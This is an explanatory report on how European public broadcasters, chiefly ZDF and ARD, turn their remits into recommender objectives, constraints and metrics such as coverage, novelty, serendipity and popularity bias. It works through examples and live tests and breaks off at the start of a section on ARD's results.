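# How public broadcasters turned serendipity, diversity and public value into recommender objectives and metrics

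## What public broadcasters ask of a recommender and how it can be measured

A public service broadcaster is a media organisation that the public owns or pays for and that has a legal duty to serve the whole population. The BBC, founded in the 1920s, was the first, and broadcasters across Europe soon adopted its mission to inform, educate and entertain. Much of their output now reaches people through apps and websites, where many of them use a recommender system, software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show each person. *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022) is a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that interviewed staff at the BBC and six other broadcasters. It reports that in 2020 at least 18 members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, personalised their video platform,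 10 their audio platform and 7 their news. Even on these platforms, editors still chose most of the page by hand.

A broadcaster's public service remit is the set of duties it has by law or charter. The BBC's remit is set out in a Royal Charter, which the corporation and the government renegotiate every ten years. The Charter lists five public purposes, including impartial news, support for learning at all ages and service to the communities of every nation and region of the United Kingdom. In the European Union, Article 5 of the Media Freedom Act requires member states to ensure that their public broadcasters provide a plurality of information and opinions impartially. Each state still defines the remit itself, according to CMPF, a research centre for media pluralism. The Act has applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission. The EBU summarises the public service mission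 in six values: universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation.

None of these values comes as a number. Under the BBC's guidelines, editors judge impartiality over the whole output and over a suitable stretch of time. It is not a property of a single article, so software that scores articles one by one cannot measure it. Universality is hard to measure because it covers people who never open the app. It also requires a broadcaster both to give the nation a common forum and to reflect how varied the nation is, and these aims do not fit together easily.

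Platforms can easily count clicks, playback starts and viewing time. These engagement metrics match the goals of a company that sells subscriptions fairly closely, but they match those of a public broadcaster less well. A click shows only which of the displayed items somebody opened, so a programme that the system never displays gets no clicks. A click on the sixth episode of a thriller also counts for as much as a click on an explainer about next week's election. A system that ranks by clicks also influences the clicks it later uses for ranking. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (2026) warns that optimising only for short-term engagement can narrow what people see to a small set of very popular items.

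Clicks still matter to public broadcasters, because they can't fulfil a duty to serve everyone if nobody watches. The 2021 goals for BBC Sounds, the BBC's audio app, began with a larger and broader audience. Engagement becomes a problem when it is the only thing measured, which happens easily because the tools for measuring it already exist. The media scholar Karin van Es found that in 2017 the EBU and the Dutch public broadcaster NPO were judging their pilot recommenders by stream starts and average-minute ratings, the same metrics that commercial services use. Diverse recommendations could therefore be an explicit design goal and still be left out of the evaluation.

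### Three steps, and where a value can enter

*Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) describes the textbook recommender, which computes a score f(u, i) for each user u and item i and shows the user the items with the highest scores. Large systems first select candidates, say 200 programmes out of 5,000, using fast rules or a simple model. A more complex model then ranks those candidates. Finally, the system re-ranks or filters the result, for instance to stop the same series from filling the row. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) points out that if the candidates are all alike, no re-ranking can make the list varied.

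The score usually comes from past behaviour. Collaborative filtering predicts that a person will like what people with similar histories liked, and content-based filtering looks for items similar to the person's past choices. Neither method accounts for the broadcaster's remit, so the broadcaster must add it, and can do so in three places.

One is the ranking objective, the quantity that the system makes as large as possible when it orders items. Engineers can mix a value into it, most simply as a weighted sum:

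score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × value

Suppose a user's list already holds one crime series, and "value" means difference from what the list already holds. A second crime series has relevance 0.9 and difference 0, and a documentary has relevance 0.6 and difference 1. The crime series scores higher with λ = 0.2, by 0.72 to 0.68, but the documentary scores higher with λ = 0.5, by 0.80 to 0.45. No data set contains the right λ, so someone at the broadcaster has to choose it. Engineers can build such a sum into the model or use it afterwards to re-rank a list that the model ordered by relevance alone.

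Findings differ on how much engagement a recommender loses by promoting public value or variety. NPO's data staff told the Ada Lovelace Institute that when they gave public value too much weight, a far smaller share of people watched what the system recommended, so they settled on a low weight. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a live test, several months long, in which a film platform re-ranked its lists to match how popular each user's usual choices were. Click-through did not fall, and users watched more varied films. Castells and Jannach offer a way to reconcile such results. Relevance and variety conflict at the limit, since random lists are very varied and mostly useless, but a working system may not have reached that limit, in which case it can improve on both.

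A constraint is a rule or minimum that recommendations must meet regardless of the ranking objective. Broadcasters call many of these constraints "business rules". In summer 2021, BBC Sounds excluded programmes that were too old or no longer available, along with certain genres and channels, and allowed only one episode per series. It also recommended local radio only to people who had listened to it before. That last rule makes sense for relevance but seems at odds with a duty to serve the regions.

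An evaluation target is a quantity or a human judgement that staff use to decide whether a recommender is good enough. The system does not optimise it. An objective shapes every list the system produces, so any gap between the metric and the goal behind it affects every list. A constraint has no further effect once a list meets it. An evaluation target affects recommendations only through the people who read the results, and they can overrule it. Some systems always leave the final decision to a person. The recommender in *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* scores films on several value signals and gives a curator a shortlist for a time slot, and the curator decides.

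### Old data and live users

Offline evaluation tests a recommender on past usage data. Engineers hide part of what people watched and check whether the system would have recommended it. An A/B test runs live, randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing what the two groups do. Hit rate measures accuracy as the share of cases in which the list contains something the user went on to choose. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives relevant items more weight near the top of the list. The total is divided by that of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

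Offline tests are quick and put no viewer at risk, but they have an important bias towards programmes that viewers were shown in the past. The data were collected while the old system and the editors decided what people saw. If a new system recommends a little-known programme that nobody was shown, the data contain no views of it, and the test counts the recommendation as a miss. Castells and Jannach report that offline and live results often correlate weakly or not at all. At the German broadcaster ARD, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) found that one model did best offline and a different, simpler one did best in the A/B test. Live tests typically run for a few weeks, which is long enough to detect a change in clicks but too short to show whether someone's tastes have widened over a year.

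### Five measures on ten programmes

Public value metrics are meant as proxies for parts of a broadcaster's remit. Five recur in the broadcasters' work, and a small invented catalogue can show how each one works.

| Programme | Genre | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Crime series | crime | 400 |
| Crime film | crime | 200 |
| Football talk show | sport | 150 |
| Hospital drama | drama | 100 |
| Quiz show | quiz | 50 |
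| Nature documentary | documentary | 40 |
| History documentary | documentary | 30 |
| Opera recording | music | 15 |
| Council debate | politics | 10 |
| Science magazine | science | 5 |

So far, Anna has watched only crime programmes and Ben only documentaries. None of the programmes they watched are still in the catalogue. The system recommends the crime series, the football talk show and the hospital drama to Anna. It recommends the football talk show, the nature documentary and the history documentary to Ben. Anna watches the crime series to the end and ignores the rest. Ben finishes the football talk show and the nature documentary.

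Coverage is the share of the recommendable catalogue that the system recommends to at least one user:

coverage = different programmes recommended to anyone / programmes in the catalogue

The two lists have six places between them and share one programme, so five different programmes appear and coverage is 5/10. Coverage doesn't measure whether anyone wanted those programmes. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) notes that random recommendations can reach very high coverage, so it adds "correct coverage", which counts a programme only if at least one person also clicked on it. Here only the crime series, the football talk show and the nature documentary count, so correct coverage is 3/10.

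Intra-list diversity is the average difference between the items in one list. For a list of n items it takes every pair once:

intra-list diversity = 2 / (n × (n − 1)) × sum of d(i, j) over all pairs

The distance d can be computed from genres, keywords or a numerical representation of the text. The crudest version is 0 for two items of the same genre and 1 for items of different genres. Anna's three pairs all differ in genre, so her list scores 1. Ben's list scores 2/3 because his two documentaries have distance 0. However, *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) argues that readers notice how many topics are present and do not compute distances between pairs. This favours counting genres, which gives three for Anna and two for Ben.

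Novelty measures how far the recommended items are little-watched rather than popular. A simple version averages, over the list, one minus each programme's share of all views:

novelty = 1/n × sum of (1 − views of i / all views)

The catalogue has 1,000 views in total, so Anna's list scores (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.78 and Ben's (0.85 + 0.96 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.93. Many researchers instead use the negative logarithm of the share of views, which widens the gaps between the scores of rarely viewed programmes. The history documentary and the science magazine score almost the same in the simple version, at 0.97 and 0.995, but 5.1 and 7.6 with a base-2 logarithm.

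Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend what is already popular. One way to measure it is to fix a group of the most popular items and count how many of the recommendations fall in it:

popularity bias = recommendations among the k most popular items / all recommendations

With k = 3, Anna's list has two such programmes and Ben's has one, so they fill three of the six places, or 50%. The system recommends the top three programmes less often than its viewers chose them (75% of all views), but far more often than if it spread recommendations evenly over the catalogue (30%).

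Serendipity is the least settled of the five. The word ordinarily means a surprising find that proves welcome. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) finds no consensus on how to measure it and cites a comparison of eight definitions, built from various forms of relevance, novelty and unexpectedness.

serendipity (unlike past choices) = items unlike the user's past choices / n

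serendipity (unlike past choices and liked) = items unlike the past choices that the user also liked / n

Grün (2023), from the German broadcaster ZDF, uses the shorter definition in a set of slides, measuring how often content lies outside a person's known areas of interest. Researchers would mostly call that unexpectedness. *Current Challenges and Visions in Music Recommender Systems Research* (2017) adds liking to the definition, and Castells and Jannach describe surprise plus value as the dominant convention. If "unlike" means a genre the person has not watched before, and finishing a programme counts as liking it, Anna's list scores 2/3 when liking is not required and 0 when it is, because she ignored both surprises. Ben's list scores 1/3 either way.

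| Measure | Anna's list | Ben's list | Better list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-list diversity | 1.00 | 0.67 | Anna's |
| Novelty | 0.78 | 0.93 | Ben's |
| Popularity bias (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.33 | Ben's |
| Serendipity, unlike past choices | 0.67 | 0.33 | Anna's |
| Serendipity, unlike past choices and liked | 0.00 | 0.33 | Ben's |

So nobody can say which list is better until someone decides what the list is for. The scores also depend on how programmes are labelled. If the archive files crime and hospital drama together as "fiction", Anna's intra-list diversity drops to 0.67 and her unlike-past-choices score to 0.33, the same as Ben's, though the programmes are the same. Interviewees at several broadcasters told the Ada Lovelace Institute that poor metadata, the machine-readable labels on programmes, was among their most serious obstacles.

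Optimising for these measures can also make recommendations worse. If the engineers replace Ben's football talk show with the opera recording, coverage rises to 6/10, Ben's novelty rises to 0.97, his popularity bias falls to zero, and intra-list diversity and the simpler serendipity score don't change. But Ben has lost the one surprise he enjoyed. A measure can detect that loss only if it takes account of what Ben did with his recommendations. If he ignores the opera, his score on the version of serendipity that includes liking falls from 1/3 to 0, and correct coverage falls from 3/10 to 2/10. Both of these measures need evidence of clicks or liking, which exists only for programmes the person has already been shown.

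Researchers have checked some of these measures against what people report. Castells and Jannach summarise studies which found that satisfaction with book recommendations peaked at moderate variety, and that too many unfamiliar films may put people off. In a large study on a shopping platform, serendipity mattered more for satisfaction than diversity or novelty alone. These findings give the measures modest support, because they cover books, films and shopping rather than news or a public broadcaster's whole output, and because satisfaction is not the broadcaster's remit.

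### One list, one person's weeks, one audience

Every measure so far except coverage describes a single list at one moment. Recommendations can also vary over time for one person and across the whole audience, and each of these three kinds of variety can change without the others. If Anna sees the same three programmes every week, each list scores a perfect 1 for intra-list diversity, but she gets nothing new all month. If she instead gets only crime one week and only documentaries the next, each list scores 0, but her month is more varied.

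VRT, the public broadcaster of Flanders, measures the longer stretch. It gives each user an affinity score for each category of content, which rises as the person watches more of that category, and then computes the entropy of the scores:

entropy = − sum over categories of p × log2(p)

where p is a category's share of the person's total affinity. Someone who watches a single genre scores 0, someone who divides their time equally between two scores 1, and between four, 2. VRT's staff value the measure because they can explain it to colleagues and follow it from one version of the recommender to the next. It still counts a quiz show and a cookery show as two kinds of thing, and a left-wing and a right-wing commentary as one.

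Coverage is the share of the catalogue that is recommended to anyone in the audience. *Recommender Systems* (2012), an older survey, also describes a measure of how much users' lists differ, which is one minus the share of programmes that two lists have in common. Anna's and Ben's lists share one programme in three, so they score 2/3.

The clearest case of individual and aggregate diversity moving in opposite directions comes from Spotify. Bengani and colleagues report that personalised podcast recommendations lowered the diversity of each listener's choices by 11.5%, while the diversity of podcasts streamed by the audience as a whole rose by almost 6%, because listeners narrowed their choices in different directions. Both kinds of diversity can also rise together. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) compared what test readers of a news service clicked in the month before a recommender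 arrived and the month after, and found more varied daily reading on every measure but one, with a substantial rise in coverage. The comparison had no control group, however, so differences between July's and August's news could explain some of the change.

The measurement period affects coverage more than any other metric. In the A/B test behind *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), each group had about 28,000 users, and nearly every article got at least one click over the whole test, so click coverage was too close to 1 to distinguish the versions. Daily coverage, however, was clearly higher in the personalised group. A national broadcaster with millions of users would reach near-full coverage sooner, so a high figure for a whole year would mean very little.

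Public broadcasters disagree about what diversity means, and most of their measures count items and categories rather than viewpoints or the groups of people who appear on screen. Genres are easy to label, while labelling viewpoints takes far more detailed tags and is politically sensitive in news. It is also unclear whether the remit requires more variety across the audience. Two people whose recommendation lists have nothing in common get the top score of 1 on the overlap measure but have no shared programme to talk about, yet the EBU's account of universality includes a public sphere in which all citizens can form their opinions. This is one reason the Ada Lovelace Institute expects most public broadcasters to leave a substantial part of the page to editors.

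## ZDF: four public value metrics for a video platform

ZDF, Germany's second national public television broadcaster, aims for "mostly complete automation and personalization" of its streaming platform, the ZDFmediathek, in compliance with its remit (Grün, 2023). *Personalization@ZDF*, a set of slides from September 2023 by Andreas Grün, technical head of ZDF's digital media department, reports that automatic recommendations already produced half of the viewing that began on the start page, and that 60% of smart TV users clicked on personalised recommendations. Every day, the system recommended and viewers used 20% of the catalogue. This is a demanding measure of coverage because it counts only programmes that somebody used and restarts the count each day.

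### The pragmatic approach of 2019

ZDF first tried to connect these recommendations to its values in 2019, with what Grün calls "a pragmatic approach" based on three principles. Recommendations should centre on the user, which meant being always relevant and available. They should be measurable, by watch time, reach, diversity and coverage. The service should be free and transparent, with no mandatory login and no hidden barriers.

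The last principle limits what the other two can achieve. Without a login, the system often has only the device's viewing history, which may include other people's viewing, and sometimes it has no data. ZDF accepted this limit because its duty to serve everyone includes people who don't want an account.

ZDF's technical measures for its models were diversity and three standard accuracy measures: the hit rate in the top ten, NDCG and MRR. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) averages one divided by the position of the first item the user chose, so a programme in second place scores 1/2 and one in tenth place 1/10.

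In the early results, viewers watched "orders of magnitude" more distinct items and more niche content. The recommended row was the most clicked one on the web and on smart TVs. Simple algorithms could partly keep up with complex ones, much as in ARD's 2025 live test. Almost any personalised row will spread viewing over many more programmes than a row that editors fill by hand, which shows every visitor the same few.

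Grün lists as an open question whether the machine learning metrics are a good proxy for business indicators such as viewing volume, and his answer is to run A/B tests. Such tests can't settle whether diversity or coverage is a good proxy for the remit, because log files don't record whether it was fulfilled. By 2021 ZDF's team was publicly describing its goals as partly competing. It was trying to satisfy accuracy metrics, business indicators, public service values and limits on computing time at once.

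A year later, in *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms*, Grün and Neufeld (2022) acknowledged that values are not easy to measure directly. They proposed translating them into "public value metrics" and tracking these alongside clicks and viewing minutes.

### The four metrics beside the wording of the remit

The 2023 slides list four public value metrics and explain each with a question. Coverage and novelty have their usual meanings. Serendipity counts anything outside a person's "prior known areas of interest", whether or not the person likes it. The question for diversity is only how diverse the content is, which leaves the metric undefined until someone chooses the labels and the distance between them.

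Grün also quotes ZDF's remit, in words that follow the broadcasting treaty between Germany's federal states. ZDF must "provide education, information, advice and entertainment, in particular culture", follow the principles of "objectivity and impartiality of reporting", and respect "diversity of opinion" and the "balance of offerings". The table compares the metrics with these phrases.

| Words of the remit | Metric that bears on it | What remains unmeasured |
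|---|---|---|
| "education, information, advice and entertainment" | Diversity, in part | How much of each kind a person gets |
| "in particular culture" | Coverage and novelty, where cultural programmes have small audiences | Whether culture gets any priority over other niche content |
| "objectivity and impartiality of reporting" | None | All of it |
| "diversity of opinion" | None | All of it, since ZDF's live test measured the diversity of topics |
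| "balance of offerings" | None | All of it, though a system that covers more of the catalogue has more to balance |

Two of the metrics, novelty and serendipity, don't correspond to any phrase in the remit. They probably come from research on recommender systems. Grün and Neufeld's 2022 reference list includes a 2016 survey by Marius Kaminskas and Derek Bridge whose title begins with "Diversity, serendipity, novelty, and coverage", the four metrics that ZDF adopted. They can still be reasonable choices, because a broadcaster that must offer culture to everyone has good reason to care whether people come across things they didn't look for. But ZDF seems to have started from existing measures and chosen those that suited the remit, so phrases with no existing measure went without one.

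Suppose the catalogue holds two documentaries on a tax reform, with the same topic label and the same number of views. One gives most of its time to supporters and the other to opponents, so together they satisfy the editors' duty of balance. A viewer who is shown only one of them gets one side of the argument, and all four metrics have the same values whichever one it is. A system could therefore show people only the side they already support, and its scores on all four metrics would not fall.

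Measuring opinion would require detailed viewpoint labels and agreement on what a balanced mix is. *Factsheet Industry workshop* (2023), from AI4Media, a European research project on AI in the media, reports that participants found editorial values hard to translate into metrics. The work needs close cooperation between editors and engineers, which is even harder to arrange when an outside company supplies the system. Participants also said they lacked benchmarks that test for media values, since existing ones focus on click-through or use a simplistic idea of diversity.

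A duty can be binding without becoming a metric. *Rechtliche Vorgaben für die Gestaltung von Software öffentlich-rechtlicher Medienplattformen* (Rhein, Dreyer and Schulz, 2021) is a legal study of how far the statutory remit can be represented, in the words of its full title, "in structures, procedures and code". ZDF relies on structures and procedures for impartiality. Editors apply it when they make and choose programmes, and supervisory boards oversee the result. That arrangement worked well when editors also decided what everybody saw. It leaves a gap when software fills most of the page, because a board can review the catalogue for balance without learning what any one person was shown.

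### How a bandit tries out programmes

ZDF's main technique for raising the four metrics is the multi-armed bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is not yet known. The name comes from a gambler who must pay to play several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to find the best one. In a recommender, the options are programmes, and each display of a programme counts as one play. The method is particularly suited to new programmes, which lack the viewing history that collaborative filtering needs.

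The algorithm works in a loop:

1. For every programme, it keeps an estimate of the reward, for example the share of displays that led to a click, and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.
2. When a visitor arrives, it chooses a programme. Mostly it takes one with a high estimate, which researchers call exploitation. Sometimes it takes one that it knows little about, which they call exploration.
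3. It observes what the visitor does with that programme. It learns nothing about the programmes it didn't show.
4. It updates the estimate and waits for the next visitor.

Bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they choose which programme to show. The simplest rule picks at random in a fixed share of cases, say 10%, and otherwise picks the current favourite. With 10,000 visits a day and three programmes, each programme gets at least about 330 displays a day, even if it started badly. Thompson sampling instead draws one click rate per programme at random from the range still consistent with the evidence, and shows the programme with the highest draw.

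Suppose thousands of displays have established a crime film's click rate as 5%, and a new opera recording has had ten displays and no clicks. Ten displays prove little, since an opera with a true rate of 8% would get no clicks in ten displays 43% of the time. If the algorithm started out treating every click rate as equally likely, it draws a rate above 5% for the opera in 57% of visits and shows the opera in those visits. After a hundred displays without a click, it shows the opera in only 0.6% of visits.

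Exploration thus gives every programme a trial, and coverage rises while the trials last. But if the reward is a click, the opera eventually disappears from the page. Promoting a value only through exploration protects unknown programmes but does little for those already found to be unpopular.

A contextual bandit softens this by taking the situation into account, which at ZDF means the visitor's segment, a group of similar users. If the opera gets clicks from 1% of all visitors but from 12% of those who watch concerts, an ordinary bandit drops it, while a contextual one keeps showing it to the concert audience. This is good for coverage and novelty but less good for serendipity, because the opera is shown to people who already watch music.

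### The "newly available" row and the personalised stage

ZDF described two uses of bandits in 2023. One was to fill a row called "Newly available", which staff at ZDFinfo, the broadcaster's documentary channel, had most recently curated by hand. The bandit chose from new programmes and from titles that editors wanted to promote. ZDF wanted to automate the row, to learn how well bandits work as recommenders, and to "optimize PSM [public service media] metrics through exploration".

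Grün doesn't state what reward the bandit received. If it was clicks, then coverage and topic diversity were by-products of exploration that ZDF used as evaluation targets. Engineers can also put the values into the score itself. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* describes a film recommender at the Swiss broadcaster RTS that does this. It scores each film on five signals: audience potential, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels and the state of the broadcasting rights. Its reward is whether the curator picked the film, so the weights on the signals come from professional choices rather than from viewers' clicks. The system can keep recommending a diverse film even when it predicts a small audience, provided that curators keep choosing such films. ZDF's wording suggests that it relied on exploration, which gives programmes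 with small audiences less protection.

ZDF ran a live A/B test of the row, comparing a contextual bandit with the editors' selection on clicks, coverage and topic diversity. Clicks and topic diversity are the informative measures, because any system that varies its picks covers more of the catalogue than a fixed row does. Grün shows the results in a chart without a written finding, but closes with the advice "Escape your own past: exploration is key!" That same month at RecSys, the main research conference on recommender systems, Grün and his colleague Xenija Neufeld presented exploration as a way to enhance public service values.

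The other use was the "personalized stage", where the bandit filled some of the large teasers at the top of the page and editors filled the rest. ZDF's stated aims here were diversity for new users and serendipity for known ones. Serendipity is measured against a user's known interests, so it can't be calculated for a first-time visitor. A varied selection also quickly reveals what a new user likes. For someone with a long history of watching crime series, finding something different is harder than finding another crime series.

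Grün's first results are that the automated teaser positions showed 150 different items each day and attracted many clicks for their position on the page. He lists the 150 items under diversity, but by the usual definitions the number measures coverage. It would be just as high if every segment saw a stage full of its favourite genre, as long as the segments had different favourites. A new user could still see five crime series in a row. The number also doesn't measure the other aim, serendipity for known users. To check both aims, ZDF would need the intra-list diversity of the stages that new users saw, and the share of items shown to known users that fell outside their known interests. Grün names "more context" and additional indicators as the next steps.

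### When diversity helps clicks

One of the 2019 findings, in Grün's words, is that "mechanical diversity" "is helpful for business KPIs" (key performance indicators, such as clicks and viewing time). By "mechanical diversity" he means randomness and forcing different programmes into the list. The finding seems odd at first, because a partly shuffled list should fit the viewer less well than one in strict order of predicted relevance.

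One likely reason is that people don't want the same thing every evening. Suppose a viewer is in the mood for crime on 60% of evenings and for a documentary on 30%, and the system can recommend two programmes. Recommending one crime series and one documentary suits 90% of evenings, compared with 60% for two crime series, even though the model correctly rates the documentary as less relevant. Randomness also keeps the page from looking the same every day and collects data on programmes that the system would otherwise never show.

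If a council debate, which this viewer never chooses, replaces the documentary, the share of suitable evenings falls back to 60%. The new list is as diverse as the one with the documentary, since both contain two genres. Diversity increased clicks only because the viewer already liked the second genre. A broadcaster that must inform everyone may well want to show the debate now and then, even though its business indicators give it no reason to.

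So the 2019 finding gives ZDF a good reason to keep some randomness in the system. It doesn't show how much weight ZDF gives to diversity, because a company that cared only about viewing time would have done the same. We could see that weight where diversity and viewing time conflict, as they did at the Dutch broadcaster NPO.

ZDF has found the same agreement in its "Next Video" use case, which decides what to offer when a programme ends. *Enhancing Recommendation Quality of the SASRec Model by Mitigating Popularity Bias* (2024), also presented at RecSys, is a ZDF study of the model behind it. SASRec (self-attention based sequential recommendation) predicts the next item from the order in which a person watched earlier ones. Engineers train it by pairing each programme that a person watched next with "negatives", programmes the person didn't watch, and adjusting the model until the watched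 programme scores higher.

Popularity bias can enter at this point. In the invented catalogue of ten programmes, the crime series had 400 of 1,000 views and the science magazine 5. If the engineers draw one negative at random for each view, the crime series is the right answer 400 times and a wrong one only about 67 times, while the science magazine is the right answer 5 times and a wrong one about 111 times. The model learns to prefer the crime series almost regardless of who is watching. If the engineers instead draw negatives in proportion to popularity, the crime series is a wrong answer about 277 times and the science magazine about 7 times, which removes much of the crime series' advantage.

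The ZDF team changed the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and the way it samples negatives. It also introduced top-k negative sampling, which concentrates training on the unwatched programmes that the model currently scores highest. The new version had less popularity bias than the standard SASRec and brought in more clicks and viewing volume. Of all ZDF's published steps, this one changes the system most deeply because it alters what the model learns, but again ZDF did not lose clicks by pursuing public value.

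The same pattern has appeared outside ZDF. In a two-week A/B test on a large news platform, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) used BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, to vary the recommendations. The lists became more diverse, click-through rose, and users in a follow-up study found the recommendations more relevant. This is somewhat encouraging for broadcasters. If diversity often increases engagement, they can diversify recommendations quite far before they have to choose between the two. The tests so far don't show how far they should go beyond that point.

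### Model cards and "one remit, many metrics"

ZDF has no metric for impartiality or transparency, though both are on its list of values. For transparency, it has chosen to publish information about its models. In a 2022 talk, it proposed model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google had introduced in 2019. A model card is a short standard document that describes what a machine learning model is for, what data went into it, how its makers evaluated it and where it falls short. Grün and Neufeld argue that the remit covers more than the final results, and that a public broadcaster should also be open about the data, the algorithms and the steps between them.

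ZDF put this into practice on a public website, algorithmen.zdf.de. Each use case, such as the personalised stage or the row that begins "Weil Du…" ("Because you…"), has an entry explaining its algorithm and metrics. The site covers classic metrics such as viewing volume and click-through rate as well as the four public value metrics. ZDF says it wants to be open about weaknesses, and the site describes its work against popularity bias. The team also talks to users through a blog. Grün's rule is that ZDF must explain publicly whatever it does, "without any ifs and buts".

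Readers of these entries can see that ZDF monitors serendipity in one place and something else in another, and they can object. Most streaming services offer less than this. However, a model card discloses information but sets no minimum. The method does not require ZDF to change a recommender whose coverage falls, or to say in advance how much coverage would be enough.

The site also reflects a conclusion that Grün sums up as "One remit, many metrics". He argues that use cases need specific algorithms and metrics, and that there is no "one and only public service media algorithm". The importance of each metric varies between use cases, and the list of metrics also changes. ZDF had recently added popularity when he spoke.

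When an episode ends and another exists, "Next Video" follows a simple rule and plays the next episode. A viewer in the middle of a series doesn't want serendipity, and a high serendipity score would mean that the product was failing. In all other cases the system looks for a matching programme. In 2023 ZDF tested two ways of finding one, a sequential model and a small language model that looked for programmes with similar content. Clicks split almost evenly, 50.88% to 49.12%, but the small language model's estimated power consumption was 99% lower for training and 93% lower for serving recommendations. Carbon neutrality is ZDF's first sustainability goal, so it had a reason to prefer the small language model that concerned neither clicks nor public value. Even so, according to the 2024 study, "Next Video" ran on SASRec, a sequential model.

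Using many metrics has a weakness because ZDF's remit applies to the broadcaster as a whole. If one row is judged on diversity and another on clicks, each can do well by its own standard while the page as a whole does badly. Suppose the stage scores high on serendipity and gets 5% of the viewing, while "Next Video" scores low and gets 40%. The average viewer would then see a rather predictable selection, even though each use case met its own standard. Flexible metrics also make it easier to judge a recommender by whatever it happens to do well. A few platform-wide measurements, weighted by what people watch, would address both problems without requiring a single algorithm. Riemann's *A Compass to Navigate the Audience* examines the ZDF-Compass, ZDF's broadcaster-wide system for measuring public value, but that system was built for ZDF's output in general and not for its recommenders.

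### Metadata, simulation and a shared platform in 2025 and 2026

Under the heading "No Diversity without Diverse Content", Grün describes another limit of the four metrics. A recommender can't suggest programmes that nobody has commissioned. Even a rich catalogue needs metadata that makes its diversity "actionable", because software can only diversify recommendations using differences that someone has labelled.

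This dependence grows as the public broadcasters combine their platforms. ZDF is working with ARD and the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio on a joint project called Streaming OS. In Germany, a public broadcaster must pass a "three-step test" before it substantially changes its online services. Its council examines the public need for the plan, its effect on competition and its cost. In May 2026, civil society groups responded to ZDF's latest plans in D64's *Stellungnahme ZDF Drei Stufen Test* (2026), which welcomes the cooperation and calls for a common metadata structure and for personalisation across the broadcasters. The common metadata needs to come first. If ZDF files nature films under "documentary" and ARD files them under "science", a joint recommender will count two nearly identical films as a diverse pair, and its diversity score will rise when the catalogues merge even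 though viewers have no wider choice.

ZDF has also rebuilt the Mediathek. According to *ZDF experimentuje s novým uspořádáním svého streamingového portálu*, a report on the Czech trade site TV Kompas, the new streaming portal drops the old structure, which followed the television channels, and sorts content more by each person's preferences, with automated and algorithmic elements. ZDF continued to use bandits, and Kiltz (2025) presented its work in *Contextual multi-armed bandits* at an EBU event on bandits in March 2025, alongside the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and VRT from Flanders.

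Most recently, ZDF and the Technical University of Munich offered students a project for the winter semester of 2025 to build a simulation for testing, in which artificial users react to recommendations. TUM's *Simulating Engagement with ZDF Recommendations* (2025) explains that A/B tests can be costly and limited in scope, and that ZDF can't control the conditions on a live platform. A simulation is cheap and can cover a simulated year, far longer than a live test of a few weeks. It could show, for instance, whether a bandit keeps trying niche programmes or stops after a month. But the artificial users have only the tastes that their designers give them, so whether a lifelong crime viewer would come to enjoy opera depends on an assumption in the code. ZDF will still need real viewers to test for serendipity.

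## ARD: a live test of five ways to fill the same list

ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters, uses coverage, diversity and popularity bias as its public value metrics, which are similar to ZDF's. It has also published full figures for them from a live test on its video platform, the ARD Mediathek, which reaches about 2.7 million people a day. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which compared five ways of filling the same list over two weeks in spring 2025.

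The list appeared on the front page of the app and in a section called "My ARD". The test delivered 1,429,439 recommendations to 109,318 logged-in users, about 13 each. ARD assigned every user at random to one of five groups. Three groups, each with 30% of the traffic, got recommendations from personalised models. A fourth group, with 5% of users, saw random subsets of a highlights list compiled by editors. The remaining 5% saw programmes picked at random from the available catalogue.

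The three models learned only from viewing histories, and ARD used the public value metrics only for evaluation. A model's coverage or popularity bias was therefore a side effect of how it predicted what people would watch.

### Three ways to learn from viewing histories

The simplest model was item-based nearest neighbours (ItemKNN). It treats two programmes as neighbours if largely the same people watched both, and it recommends the neighbours of what a person has already watched. In its basic form, the similarity of programmes A and B is

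similarity = people who watched both / √(viewers of A × viewers of B)

Suppose 100 people watched a nature documentary, 25 watched a film about glaciers, and 20 watched both. The similarity is 20/50 = 0.4. A hit crime series has 10,000 viewers, including 50 of the documentary's viewers, so its similarity to the documentary is 50/1,000 = 0.05. More of the documentary's viewers watched the crime series than the glacier film, but the glacier film is a much closer neighbour because the formula divides by audience size. This may be one reason ItemKNN had the lowest popularity bias of the three models. ARD's version used ten neighbours and a weighting method from text search that gives very common events less weight.

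Matrix factorization starts from a huge, almost empty table with a row for each user and a column for each programme. ARD's model describes each user and each programme with 600 numbers. It predicts a user's interest in a programme by multiplying the two sets number by number and adding up the products. ARD calculated the numbers with Alternating Least Squares (ALS), which holds the programmes' numbers fixed while it calculates the users', then does the reverse. ARD ran 15 rounds of this.

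The third model, Mult-DAE, is a denoising autoencoder, a type of neural network. It compresses a person's viewing history into a short code, here 190 numbers, and then tries to rebuild the whole history from it. During training it gets histories with some programmes missing and learns to fill the gaps. Given a user's history, the trained model also gives high scores to some programmes the person hasn't watched, and these become the recommendations.

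ARD trained all three on each user's last 500 viewing events from the previous 90 days, and retrained them every other day during the test. It also applied the same business rules to all five groups, removing programmes the user had already watched and news older than 48 hours, and allowing only the first episode of the first season of any series.

### The simplest model did best with live users

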